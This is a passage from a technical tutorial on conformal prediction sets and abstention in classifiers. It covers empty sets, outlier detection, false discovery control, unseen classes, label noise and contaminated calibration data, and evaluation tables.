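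A target may also be impossible to meet at any α. If 10% of the inputs are outliers spread evenly between −10 and 14, raising α from 0.01 to 0.10 lowers the false labelling rate only from 4.1% to 3.2%. Even the smallest regions around the two centres contain some outliers, so no α brings the rate below 2.3%. A target of abstaining on 95% of outliers can be met, but only at α = 0.76, where the classifier also abstains on about three quarters of inliers. Users should therefore check inlier abstention before accepting the level a target implies.

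The conformal guarantee holds only for an error level that the user fixed in advance. If the user tries many levels on the same data and keeps the most attractive one, coverage is no longer guaranteed to be exactly 1 − α, though the difference should be small when each class has many held-out examples.

### Asking for single labels

Choosing α is only part of the decision, because the size of the sets at a given α depends on what the classifier minimizes. Average set size treats the step from one label to two like the step from nine to ten. In practice the first step often matters more, because a set with two labels may need a person to look at it. Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2025), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, therefore minimize

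P(more than one label) + λ · (average set size)

while keeping overall coverage at 1 − α. They call the method SOCOP.

For each input, SOCOP sorts the labels by posterior and decides how many to keep from the top. Let η be the value of a unit of coverage. Keeping k labels gives a total of

[1 if k > 1, otherwise 0] + λ · k − η · (sum of the k highest posteriors)

and the best k is the one with the lowest total. As η grows, the set can only gain labels. The score of a label is the value of η at which it enters, and conformal calibration sets the cut-off.

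Suppose the posteriors are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and λ = 0.4. The set is empty up to η = 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67, and then contains the first label. Adding only the second label would increase the penalty by 1.4 for 0.3 of coverage, or 4.67 per unit. Adding both remaining labels increases it by 1.8 for 0.4 of coverage, or 4.5 per unit, so the set grows from one label to three at η = 4.5. The penalty for giving more than one label applies only once, so the third label adds just 0.4.

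The next table compares SOCOP with the posterior sets of Sadinle and colleagues at 95% coverage. Each cell gives the average set size, then the share of sets with more than one label.

| Data and model | Posterior sets | SOCOP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 2.27; 47% | 2.48; 37% |
| ImageNet, ViT-H/14 | 1.29; 22% | 1.36; 18% |
| Images of kidney cells, ResNet-50 | 2.65; 79% | 2.85; 64% |
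| Multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.43; 68% | 2.48; 59% |

SOCOP considerably reduces the number of sets with several labels while increasing the average set size by at most 9%. Too small a λ increases the average much more. At λ = 0, the classifier returns either the top label or every label, so with ResNet-152 only 25% of the sets had more than one label, but the average size was 249. Wang and colleagues choose λ at the bend of the curve that relates average size to the share of sets with several labels. They also describe a version that penalizes only sets above a chosen size, for instance when two employees can each check one label.

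SOCOP does not help with outliers because it uses posteriors. The first label enters the set at η = λ divided by the highest posterior. This value is lowest when the highest posterior is one, so the outlier at x = 10 would be among the last inputs to get an empty set. An empty set also counts as a success under the objective, since it does not contain more than one label. At λ = 0, the classifier never abstains.

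### Error–reject curves

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues accept a prediction only when the set contains a single label. They judge a two-class classifier by its error rate on accepted predictions and the share of inputs it rejects, and plot one against the other as α varies. If an expert must examine every rejected input and errors are not disastrous, the user can look for the lowest error rate at a manageable share of rejections. If errors matter more, the user can choose a tolerable error rate and read off the share of rejections it requires.

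Some rejection rates can't be reached at any α. On a dataset about whether chemicals are biodegradable, a nearest-neighbour score gave a single label to at most about 40% of inputs, so the classifier always rejected at least about 60%. In the two-curve example, the lowest possible rejection rate is 2.3%, at α = 0.0455.

Two different error levels can also give the same rejection rate. In the two-curve example, the classifier rejects 7.7% of inliers both at α = 0.01, mostly because they get two labels, and at α = 0.088, because they get none. The error rate among single labels is 0.5% at the lower level and 1.2% at the higher. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues advise taking the lower α, which is right if all inputs are inliers. With enough outliers, the higher α is better, because it gives a single label to 28% of the evenly spread outliers, compared with 33% at the lower α.

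Users can estimate the curve from an unlabelled batch of inliers, but it becomes noisy at a high α, where few single labels remain.

Changing α only moves the classifier along its trade-off curve, and improving the curve requires a better score. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) studies how far such curves fall short of an ideal one and finds that calibrating the probabilities cannot by itself correct a score that ranks inputs in the wrong order.

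### Training the decision to abstain

All the methods above use α both to set coverage and to decide when to abstain. *Selective prediction-set models* separates these tasks by jointly training one part of the model to decide whether to answer and another to produce the prediction set. The user sets the coverage for answered inputs only, so abstentions don't count as misses, and separately sets the penalty c for abstaining. With density sets, abstentions do count as misses, so in the two-curve example at α = 0.05 the sets cover 95% of all inliers but 97.9% of those that get a label.

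Besides the usual loss, training includes a penalty of λ per unit of input space in which the model answers. Around an input x, answering costs p(x) · loss(x) + λ, while abstaining costs p(x) · c. The model should therefore answer only if

loss(x) ≤ c − λ / p(x)

where loss(x) is the expected loss. The model abstains if the label is too uncertain, and it also abstains wherever the marginal density is below λ / c, however certain the label seems. A separate outlier detector would use a fixed density threshold, whereas this rule demands more certainty as the density falls.

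In the two-curve example, suppose the loss is the entropy of the posterior, with c = 0.5 and λ = 0.001. The model then abstains between about 1.64 and 2.36, where the classes meet, and below −3.03 and above 7.03. With λ = 0, it would abstain only in the middle interval, as Chow's rule does.

Adding the ordinary prediction loss on all training inputs as a further penalty lets the model keep learning from inputs it abstains on. Without this penalty, a model that abstained on half of the data would learn only from the other half.

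The study tested this on handwritten digits by training on 0 to 8 and leaving out 9. It set c at about 0.30, the entropy when one digit has a probability of 0.95 and the other eight split the rest equally. The table gives the share of images each model answered.

| Model | Digits 0 to 8 | Digit 9 | Clothing | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on entropy | 96.8% | 23.0% | 26.0% | 15.6% |
| Threshold plus outlier detector | 96.4% | 23.0% | 19.3% | 0% |
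| Trained decision, without the penalty on space | 96.8% | 25.0% | 24.8% | 22.1% |
| Trained decision, with the penalty on space | 94.3% | 14.7% | 8.8% | 0% |

Most of the gain came from the penalty on space, since a trained decision without it did no better than a simple threshold. Part of the gain came from the full model abstaining more often in general. It abstained on 5.7% of the known digits, compared with 3.2% for the threshold, and a stricter threshold would also have abstained on more of the unfamiliar images.

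The penalty requires sampling from a bounded space. Almost all arrangements of pixels are noise, so sampling from them would teach the model little about the boundary between digits and other images. The researchers instead reduced the images to a smaller number of features, drew a box around the training data in that feature space, and converted points sampled from the box back to images.

They also trained models to predict deaths in intensive care, using data from patients over fifty without age as an input, and tested them on younger patients. The full model made predictions for 42% of the younger patients, with an average loss of 0.48. With a threshold on entropy, the figures were 66% and 0.95. Each abstention counted as a loss of 0.5, so if the reported averages include abstentions, as they did for the digits, the threshold did worse than always abstaining, and the full model did only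 slightly better.

This approach has no exact coverage guarantee, so users have to measure coverage on held-out data. For models trained on all age groups, coverage was 94% with a 90% target when predicting deaths, and 76% with an 80% target when predicting length of stay.

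## What an empty set shows, and what it does not

Building a prediction set amounts to running a hypothesis test for each class on whether the input x could belong to it. The classifier drops a label when its p-value, roughly the share of the class's held-out members that are at least as unusual as x, is at most α. The set is empty when every p-value is at most α.

### No correction for the number of classes

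Statisticians who run many tests usually make each one stricter, because every extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. Empty sets need no such correction. Suppose x comes from class A and there are 999 other classes. The set can be empty only if the test for A rejects x, so

P(empty set | class A) ≤ P(p-value of A ≤ α | class A) ≤ α

The other 999 tests cannot raise this probability. Any rejection by those tests is correct, because x does not belong to their classes. The same argument works for every known class, and therefore for any mixture of them.

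An empty set is evidence of an outlier only if outliers get empty sets more often than inliers do, and the probability that the input is an outlier also depends on how common outliers are. At α = 0.05, density sets in the two-curve example are empty for 2.9% of inliers and 67% of outliers spread evenly between −10 and 14. The share of empty sets that belong to outliers is only 19% if 1% of inputs are such outliers, but 85% if 20% are. An empty set at α = 0.05 therefore doesn't mean that the input has a 95% chance of being an outlier.

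### A label does not certify an inlier

A label stays in the set when its test fails to reject, but this does not show that x belongs to the class. An outlier at x = 4 is indistinguishable from the most typical member of class B, so it gets {B}. If half of all inputs were the evenly spread outliers, a quarter of the inputs given a label would be outliers, even though coverage would still be 95% for both classes.

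To certify that x is an inlier, one would have to reject the hypothesis that it is an outlier. That requires knowing what outliers look like, and the held-out data contain none.

### False alarms in a large batch

With 10,000 inliers and α = 0.05, the expected number of false alarms is at most 500. Density sets in the two-curve example would produce about 290. If the batch also contained 100 outliers around x = 10, nearly all of them would get empty sets, but about three quarters of the empty sets would belong to inliers.

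When someone has to follow up on every flagged input, such as a bank transaction that might be fraudulent, it is more useful to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of inliers among the flagged inputs. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure from 1995, works as follows for m new inputs.

1. Compute one p-value per input for the hypothesis that the input is an inlier.
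2. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
3. Find the largest r for which the r-th lowest p-value is at most r · α / m.
4. Flag the r inputs with the lowest p-values.

At most about m · t inliers have a p-value below a threshold t. If r inputs fall below it, the share of false alarms among them is at most about m · t / r, and the procedure takes the highest threshold that keeps m · t / r at or below α.

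Suppose the batch has 10,000 inliers and 100 outliers, and all the outliers are more unusual than any of 9,999 calibration inputs. The threshold is then about 0.0005, and the procedure flags roughly 105 inputs, of which about five are inliers. However, the test is much stricter. For a single bell curve, the cut-off moves from 1.96 to about 3.5 standard deviations, so the procedure misses outliers that are only moderately unusual.

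The procedure also needs a large calibration set. With only 199 calibration inputs, no p-value can be below 0.005, and the procedure can flag inputs at that value only if at least 1,010 of them share it. Only 100 outliers and about 50 inliers do, so it flags nothing.

### P-values that share calibration data

The original proof for Benjamini–Hochberg assumed independent p-values. Conformal p-values are not independent, because every new input is compared with the same calibration data. If those data happen to contain few unusual inputs, the p-values of all new inputs will be too low.

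Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) showed in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that, with n calibration inputs, the correlation between the p-values of any two inliers is only 1/(n + 2), but these small correlations add up over a large batch. As a result, Fisher's combination test, which pools all the p-values to check whether a batch contains any outliers, can raise too many false alarms. With three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs, its false alarm rate approaches 20.5% in large samples instead of the intended 5%.

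Benjamini–Hochberg remains valid despite the dependence between p-values because a higher p-value for one inlier can only make high p-values for the other inputs more likely. Earlier work had shown that this condition, known as positive regression dependence, is sufficient, and Bates and colleagues proved that conformal p-values satisfy it. The false discovery rate is then at most α times the share of inliers in the batch.

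Their theorem applies to a single reference population. A user with several known classes could pool them and score each input by its marginal density, but the guarantee would then hold only if the class proportions stayed the same. Using the largest of the class p-values avoids that requirement, but the theorem does not directly cover this method.

This limit, like coverage, holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration inputs, one such adjustment raises a p-value from 0.025 to about 0.038 and the lowest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046, so fewer outliers fall below the threshold.

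### False discoveries class by class

MMDCP, the simplified-distance method of Lin and colleagues, applies Benjamini–Hochberg separately to each class. A discovery for class k is an input whose prediction set excludes k, and it is false if the input belongs to k. The method limits the share of false discoveries, both within each class and pooled across classes.

We can infer little about empty sets from either limit. In a simulation with four known classes and α = 0.05, the false discovery rate was about 1% for each class and for the pooled measure, but 12.9% among the inputs flagged as outliers.

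A rough calculation accounts for the gap. The test batch had 750 inliers and 250 outliers, so if the classes were equally common, each had about 188 members. At 95% coverage, each class wrongly rejected about nine of its own members. It also correctly rejected more than 800 other inputs, most of them members of other classes, so only about 1% of its roughly 820 rejections were false discoveries. Correctly rejecting members of other classes does not produce empty sets. The 288 or so empty sets came from the 250 outliers and the roughly 38 inliers rejected by their own class, so about 13% of them belonged to inliers.

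The pooled measure is weaker still because it counts every class as having at least one discovery. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a method always makes one discovery for the first of two classes and none for the second. If that discovery is false 15% of the time, the ordinary false discovery rate is 15%, but the pooled measure is 7.5%.

### Reporting only informative sets

Some users act only on small sets and send the remaining inputs for further tests, which changes the miss rate among the sets they act on. A set with every label never misses, so if 40% of inputs get such a set and 5% of all sets miss, the miss rate among the others is 5/60, or 8.3%. Discarding empty sets lowers the miss rate among the rest, because an empty set for an inlier is always a miss.

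In *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026) limit the false coverage rate, the expected share of reported sets that miss the true label. They describe an earlier method by Gazin and colleagues that selects inputs with Benjamini–Hochberg and then builds prediction sets for them at a stricter level. If it selects 600 of 1,000 inputs at α = 0.05, it builds the sets at level 0.05 · 600/1,000 = 0.03.

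Their own method decides jointly whether to report a set and which one. Let P be the estimated probability that a candidate set contains the true label, w the usefulness of the set, and μ a weight on reliability. The candidate's value is

w · P + μ · (P − (1 − α))

The method picks the candidate with the highest value and reports it only if that value is positive. Suppose α = 0.1, the posteriors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, only sets of one or two labels count as informative, and w is one divided by the number of labels in the set. The best single label has value 0.5 − 0.4μ, and the best pair has value 0.4 − 0.1μ. The method reports the single label when μ is below 1/3, the pair when μ is between 1/3 and 4, and nothing when μ is above 4. It uses the calibration data to find the smallest μ that keeps the estimated share of misses at or below α.

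The guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data, so it does not apply to outliers. The method uses posteriors, so at x = 10 in the two-curve example it reports {B} whenever it reports any sets.

### Classes that the sample has missed

An input can lack a known label without being an outlier in the sense used so far. A botanist who has photographed 100 plants may next photograph a species that was always in the meadow but not yet in the collection. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) study this situation in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*. They assume that all inputs, including those with new labels, are exchangeable draws from one population. A picture of a shoe among the plants would violate this assumption.

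A set built only from labels seen so far cannot contain a new one. Xie and colleagues show that its coverage lies between

1 − α − P(new label) and the smaller of 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) and 1 − P(new label)

where n is the number of labelled examples. The lower limit follows from counting the misses. Every new label is a miss, and conformal calibration allows misses on seen labels with probability at most α. The loss of coverage can therefore be as large as the chance of a new label.

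Their example is the Dirichlet process, a standard model of populations with infinitely many labels. After n examples, the next label is new with probability θ / (θ + n), where θ controls how often new labels appear. Otherwise it repeats an earlier label, with common labels more likely. With θ = 100 and n = 100, the next label is new half the time, so coverage cannot exceed 0.5, well below the target of 0.9. With 9,900 examples, the chance of a new label falls to 1%, which raises the limit on coverage to 0.99.

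### The joker label

Xie and colleagues add a "joker" to the possible answers, which stands for every label not seen so far. The joker belongs in the set unless there is enough evidence that the label is not new. The test for this uses an idea that I. J. Good published in 1953 and that also bears Alan Turing's name: labels that have appeared exactly once show how often new ones turn up. If M of the n examples have such a label, the p-value for "this label is new" is

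(M + 1) / (n + 1)

To see why it is valid, add the new example to the other n. If its label is new, M + 1 labels appear exactly once in the enlarged sample, and the new example has one of them. Under exchangeability, each of the n + 1 examples is equally likely to have come last, so the chance that the last one has a label that appears only once is (M + 1) / (n + 1).

This p-value does not depend on what the input looks like. A sharper version counts only those of the M examples that are at least as similar to examples with frequently seen labels as the new input is. Xie and colleagues measure this similarity with an outlier score fitted to examples whose labels appear at least twice. With n = 1,000 and M = 80, the simple p-value is 81/1,001, or about 0.081. If only nine of the 80 examples are that similar, the p-value falls to 10/1,001, or about 0.01.

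Another test checks the opposite hypothesis, that the label has been seen before. It combines separate tests for labels that have appeared once, twice and so on. Unlike the class tests behind an empty set, these tests need a correction, because each limits the joint probability that the label has a given frequency and that the test rejects that frequency, and these probabilities add up over the frequencies.

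The two tests determine the answer:

- If only "new" is rejected, the answer is an ordinary prediction set.
- If only "seen before" is rejected, it is the joker alone.
- In all other cases, it is the ordinary set plus the joker.

The answer can miss the true label in three ways, so the method splits α into three parts. One part is for seen labels that the ordinary set omits, one is for new labels when the joker is missing, and one is for seen labels that get only the joker. With α = 0.1, the split might be 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. The sum of the parts limits the total probability of a miss, but splitting α makes the sets larger than necessary when new labels never occur.

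Xie and colleagues choose the split by cross-validation, which tries several splits on held-out parts of the data and penalizes both large sets and unnecessary jokers. The guarantee strictly requires a split fixed in advance, but coverage held up in their experiments. In simulations with 2,000 examples and a 90% target, the coverage of ordinary sets fell below the target as new labels became more common, while sets with the joker met it. The same happened on photographs of 2,000 celebrities, with an 80% target, when there were few labelled photographs.

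### Empty set, joker or every label

The three answers support different conclusions.

| Answer | What the guarantee supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Empty set | At most a share α of inliers get this answer | Whether the input is an outlier, a member of an unseen class or an unlucky inlier |
| Joker alone | Inputs with a seen label get this answer with a probability no higher than its part of α | Which new class it is, and whether the input comes from the population at all |
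| Every known label | If the input is an inlier, the set contains its label | Which label is right, and whether the input is an inlier |

A user who gets an empty set should first check the input, for instance for a broken sensor or a picture from the wrong source. A set that contains only the joker is a reason to ask an expert to name the class and add it to the training data. But such sets can be wrong more often than their error budget suggests. If the budget is 1% of all inputs and only 2% of inputs get such a set, up to half of those sets could be wrong.

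When a prediction set contains every known label, the remedy is more measurements if the classes overlap at x, or more labelled data if the classes have too few held-out examples.

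## Checking whether the classifier abstains on the right inputs

A test needs labelled inliers that were not used to fit the score or set the thresholds. It also needs several groups of outliers that were not used to choose the score or α. Five measurements, taken in this order, reveal most faults.

1. Coverage of each class. If it is well below 1 − α, the calibration has failed, and the other four figures describe a different classifier from the one the user asked for.
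2. Inlier abstention, the share of inliers that get an empty set.
3. Outlier abstention, measured separately for far outliers, near outliers and corrupted inputs.
4. Average set size on inliers.
5. The share of outliers that get exactly one label. These are the most harmful errors, because the answer gives nobody a reason to check the input.

Far outliers are easy to find, since any unrelated dataset can supply them. To get near outliers, one can hold out a known class, train the classifier on the rest and test it on the held-out class. The network that supplies the features must also be trained without that class, or it will already have learned to recognize it.

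Corrupted inputs need a separate check because they still have a true label. Suppose a faulty sensor in the two-curve example adds 3 to every reading from class A. With density sets at α = 0.05, 83% of these inputs get only the wrong label, B, and just 2% get an empty set. If the fault subtracts 3 instead, 85% get an empty set. Averaging over both faults would hide how often the first one leads to a wrong label.

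### What coverage hides

Coverage does not depend on how the classifier treats outliers. The table compares three rules for the two bell curves at α = 0.05. The third uses random scores. All the outliers have a standard deviation of 1.

| Measurement | Posterior sets | Density sets | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of each class | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Inlier abstention | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.25% |
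| Outlier abstention, mean 10 | 0% | almost 100% | 0.25% |
| Outlier abstention, mean 6 | 0% | 52% | 0.25% |
| Outlier abstention, mean 2 | 28% | 3% | 0.25% |
| Average set size on inliers | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.90 |
| Outliers with one label, mean 6 | 100% | 48% | 9.5% |

Coverage does not distinguish these rules. Random sets do best on the last row because they give most outliers both labels, and only the average set size shows that they are useless. Whether posteriors or densities work better depends on which of the three kinds of outlier is tested. In Guan and Tibshirani's ten-feature simulation, three methods with nearly the same coverage also abstained on very different shares of the outliers, from 20% to 84%.

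Overall coverage can also meet the target when coverage of a rare class is low, because higher coverage of a common class can make up for it. Coverage above the target may only mean that the prediction sets are too large.

A working classifier can appear faulty when the test set is small. If a class has 200 test examples and a true coverage of 95%, the measured coverage has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Setting the threshold from 199 held-out examples adds about the same amount of variation. Together they give a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so a measured coverage of 91% is weak evidence of a fault.

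The same applies to comparisons between outlier scores. Novello and colleagues divided about 530,000 images of house numbers into 53 calibration sets of 10,000 and measured the false alarm rate for each at a nominal 10%. The rate varied from set to set as the theory predicts, so they propose a corrected AUROC that allows for the possibility that the test data underestimate the false alarm rate. At 99% confidence, the correction usually lowered the AUROC by one or two points. For nearest neighbours on the near outliers of CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell from 90.7% to 89.7%, and leading methods often differ by less than that.

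### Familiar and novel molecules

Held-out data can also be the wrong kind. In *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, Srivastava and Kassetty (2026) tested this on molecules. They predicted lipophilicity (how readily a compound dissolves in fat rather than water) for 4,200 molecules, and whether the compound crosses the blood–brain barrier for another 1,975, of which 76% do.

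Chemists group molecules by scaffold, the core of rings and links left after removing the side chains. The researchers trained a model on molecules with the more common scaffolds and tested it on molecules whose scaffold occurred only once in the dataset. They kept the model and the test molecules fixed and changed only the calibration data, which came either from the training scaffolds or from other novel ones. As a control, they split all the molecules at random. They repeated everything 18 times with a target of 90%.

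Lipophilicity is a number, so each prediction set is an interval, and coverage is the share of molecules whose measured value lies inside its interval. For the blood–brain barrier, the sets contain labels. The software added the most probable label to any set that would otherwise have been empty, and the researchers also calculated the results without this step.

| Calibration data | Coverage, lipophilicity | Coverage, barrier | Coverage, barrier, without filling | Empty sets, without filling |
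|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.905 | 0.930 | 0.906 | 2.6% |
| Familiar scaffolds | 0.841 | 0.968 | 0.945 | 2.3% |
| Novel scaffolds | 0.904 | 0.952 | 0.901 | 5.3% |

For lipophilicity, calibrating on familiar scaffolds gave intervals that were too narrow, with an average width of 2.67 compared with 3.08 when calibrating on novel ones. The model is more accurate on molecules that resemble its training data, so calibrating on them underestimates its error on novel scaffolds. Calibrating on novel scaffolds fixed this, but it required measured values for 428 such molecules. The researchers mention other possible remedies they did not test, such as keeping some scaffolds out of training and calibrating on those.

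Coverage on the barrier task stayed above 90% even with familiar scaffolds, but this was not guaranteed. In the random split, coverage was 93% overall but only 79% for molecules that do not cross the barrier. With novel scaffolds, using separate thresholds for the two classes raised coverage of this minority class from 87% to 94% and increased the average set size from 1.10 to 1.19.

Between 2.3% and 5.3% of the answers were empty sets before they were filled. Anyone testing the finished software would have concluded that it never abstains and that its coverage is comfortably above the target. In the random split and with novel scaffolds, most of the coverage above the target came from filling the empty sets.

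However, comparing coverage with and without filling shows that the label added to these empty sets was right in roughly nine cases out of ten or more, so the empty sets were not warnings of novelty. They probably came from the randomized method that produced the sets, which adds labels in order of probability and sometimes drops the last one at random to bring coverage down to the target. When one label has nearly all the probability, it is the only label in the set, so dropping it leaves the set empty even though the molecule is very easy to classify.

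### Which molecules the model declined

Srivastava and Kassetty also ranked the test molecules by uncertainty and abstained on the most uncertain. For lipophilicity, they used the width of the interval. For the barrier, the ranking was almost the same as ranking by disagreement among three models. They compared these uncertainty scores with each molecule's novelty, which is its dissimilarity to the nearest training molecule, and its local label variance, which is how much the measured labels varied among its ten nearest training molecules.

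| Correlation with the abstention score | Lipophilicity | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Local label variance | 0.309 | 0.528 |
| Novelty | 0.184 | 0.158 |
| Local label variance, controlling for novelty | 0.254 | 0.497 |
| Novelty, controlling for local label variance | 0.067 | 0.047 |

The model mostly abstained on molecules whose neighbours had differing labels, and novelty had little additional effect. Novelty and label variance are hard to separate completely, because novel molecules have more distant neighbours, whose labels vary more. This preference was a disadvantage for lipophilicity, where the model's errors were more closely related to novelty (0.220) than to local label variance (0.156).

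Calibration could not have changed this ranking by width, because it widens every lipophilicity interval by the same amount.

Abstaining did not improve the choice of compounds either. The researchers picked the 124 test molecules with the highest predicted lipophilicity, and 61.5% of them were hits, meaning their measured lipophilicity was high. When the researchers removed the 20% of molecules with the widest intervals before picking, the share fell to 59.1%. Removing the 20% most novel molecules gave 60.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. In a later, exploratory comparison, removing novel molecules helped slightly when the researchers picked only 5% of the molecules.

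They also selected compounds with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at a target of 20% false discoveries. The actual rate was 30% with familiar scaffolds and 17% with novel ones. But with novel scaffolds, the procedure selected nothing in a third of the runs.

The study is a preprint that covers only gradient-boosted trees, two predicted properties and one way of splitting the scaffolds. Its abstention scores measure the spread of labels or predictions, not density. The results are therefore a warning about uncertainty scores in general, but they don't show how well a density rule would have found the novel molecules.

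### Wrong labels and outlier abstention

Barreto de Farias and de Castro (2025), in *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations*, corrupted the training labels of BCOPS, the method that compares each class with the arriving inputs. They used random forests, a coverage target of 95% and three datasets:

- the two-class, ten-feature simulation of Guan and Tibshirani;
- a simulation with ten classes of 500 training inputs each, where every class stood out in one feature and the outliers differed in all ten;
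- handwritten digits, with 36,017 training images of 0 to 5 and the digits 6 to 9 as outliers.

The researchers raised the level of label noise in steps. At a noise level of 10%, each training label had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random draw from the known classes.

Coverage was stable up to about 40% noise in the two-class simulation, and its average almost never fell below 95% on the other two datasets. It rose slightly at low noise levels, and the researchers suspect this was because the prediction sets contained most of the classes. However, abstention on outliers dropped markedly within the first 10% of noise on all three datasets, then recovered as the noise increased further.

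The noise levels for two classes are hard to interpret. The researchers say the abstention curve is symmetric because high noise swaps the two labels. But a random draw returns the original label half the time, so by their formula the labels at 100% noise would be random. The curve makes more sense if the program always switched to the other label.

Density sets on the two bell curves can reproduce the fall and recovery. Suppose some inputs labelled A come from B and some labelled B come from A, and the rule uses the exact density of each mislabelled class at α = 0.05. The outliers have mean 6.

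| Wrong labels | Left edge of A's region | True coverage | Outlier abstention | Average set size on inliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.96 | 95.0% | 52% | 0.97 |
| 5% | −2.43 | 98.8% | 33% | 1.21 |
| 10% | −2.24 | 98.2% | 41% | 1.65 |
| 20% | −2.03 | 97.5% | 49% | 1.83 |
| 50% | −1.645 | 95.0% | 64% | 1.90 |

The rule is allowed to exclude 5% of the inputs labelled A. With clean labels, it excludes the members of A farthest from the centre. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the mislabelled inputs around x = 4 make up most of the excluded 5%, because they lie where inputs labelled A are rare. The rule then has to keep true members much farther from the centre, and the wider region accepts more outliers.

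With more wrong labels, the area around x = 4 becomes dense enough to join A's region. The exclusions move back to the outer tails and abstention on outliers recovers, but most inliers now get both labels. At 50% wrong labels, the two regions are identical, and every non-empty set is {A, B}. BCOPS must also keep 95% of the inputs labelled A, so the same process probably explains its results. A user who looked only at coverage and outlier abstention might mistake the recovery for an improvement.

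### Outliers among the calibration data

Unnoticed outliers in the calibration data also raise the threshold for rejection. Suppose 50 of 999 calibration inputs are outliers, all more unusual than any inlier. At α = 0.05, the classifier then rejects a new input only if it is more unusual than at least one of those 50.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured the loss with CIFAR-10 photographs as inliers and six other image collections as outliers. They aimed for false alarms on 1% of inliers. In their remedy, a person checks the 50 most unusual calibration images and removes only the confirmed outliers. The table shows the approximate share of detections lost compared with using clean calibration data.

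| Outliers in calibration data | Detections lost | Detections lost after checking 50 images | False alarms if removed unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 0% | 1.7% |
| 3% | 35% | 2% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 49% | 9% | 3.6% |

The last column shows the effect of deleting the most unusual images without looking at them. This also removes genuine inliers, so the threshold moves too far inwards and false alarms rise above the target. Replacing the calibration data with a clean sample of 50 images didn't work either, because no image can then have a p-value as low as 0.01.

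Cleaning the labels also makes prediction sets smaller. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) notes that calibrating on noisy labels as if they were correct produces large sets, especially when there are many classes. *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (2026) reduced the share of wrong labels in a calibration set from 4.6% to below 0.9%. The sets became smaller, and coverage stayed above its 90% target.

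Cleaning the calibration data cannot repair features that a network learned from wrong labels. *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) applied 20 outlier detectors to 396 image classifiers. When human annotators had mislabelled 9% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the median AUROC fell by over 5%. Detectors based on distances between features were the most robust. Many detectors could not distinguish outliers from inliers that the network had misclassified, and the top softmax probability was often no better than chance. Abstention is therefore worth measuring separately for correctly and incorrectly classified inliers.

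According to *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2025), training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels improve classification but are largely ineffective for detecting outliers. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that, for Mahalanobis scores, a large training set with some wrong labels gave better class statistics than a small clean one, so discarding most of the data to get perfect labels can be a mistake.

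### Images altered to fool the classifier

An adversarial image is one altered, often invisibly, to make a classifier mislabel it. Hechtlinger and colleagues claimed in 2018 that their density rule would probably give such images either an empty set or one that includes the true label. They altered 200 ImageNet photographs with four standard methods and tested the rule on them at α = 0.5 and α = 0.25.

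Two of the methods searched for the smallest change that would produce any wrong label. For these images, the prediction sets contained the true label about as often as for ordinary photographs, 50% of the time at α = 0.5 and 76% at α = 0.25, but they also contained the wrong label 38% and 70% of the time. The other two methods targeted a particular wrong label and changed the images more. At α = 0.5, the sets contained the true label for at most 11% of the images and the intended wrong label for at most 10%, and most sets were empty. At α = 0.25, the intended wrong label appeared in 14% of the sets for one method and 26% for the other.

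The results are mixed, and they would look worse at a practical error level such as α = 0.05. Lowering α never removes labels from a set, so the wrong labels would appear at least as often as they do at α = 0.25. The empty sets at α = 0.5 are less impressive because a quarter of ordinary photographs also got empty sets.

The attacks targeted an ordinary classifier, ResNet-50, and Hechtlinger and colleagues describe none that targeted the density rule itself. Someone who knew the rule could try to alter an image so that its features fell in a dense part of the wrong class, and the test does not measure how hard that would be. The coverage guarantee does not apply to altered images, because they are not exchangeable with the held-out photographs. A convincing test would have to give the attacker full knowledge of the density estimates and thresholds.

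### From symptom to remedy

Several faults produce the same symptom, so the table lists the causes to check first.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No empty sets at all, even for random noise | The software fills empty sets, the posterior thresholds sum to at most one, or the densities have been rounded to zero | Turn off the filling, use a density or density ratio as the score, and compute with logarithms |
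| One class in every set | The class has too few held-out examples for the chosen α | Collect more examples, raise α for that class, or leave it out and accept zero coverage for it |
| Empty sets for clearly more than a share α of inliers | The classes have changed since calibration, or the same examples served to fit the score and set the threshold | Recalibrate on recent labelled inputs that the score has not seen |
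| Empty sets mainly where known classes meet | The score is a posterior | Use a density or density ratio, or return several labels there |
| Far outliers get one label | The score only compares classes with one another, perhaps because a later step makes the scores sum to one | Use a score that falls far from the data, and threshold it before any rescaling |
| Far outliers get empty sets, but near ones get a label | The features do not separate the near outliers from the known classes | Train better features, or use a batch of new inputs that contains such outliers |
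| Coverage above the target, with large sets | Wrong labels or outliers in the calibration data, or filled empty sets | Check the labels of the least typical held-out examples |
| Good overall coverage, but poor coverage of one class | All classes share one threshold | Set a separate threshold for each class |
| Most inliers get several labels, although an ordinary classifier separates the classes well | Features that the classes share dominate the density | Use a density ratio, or select the features |
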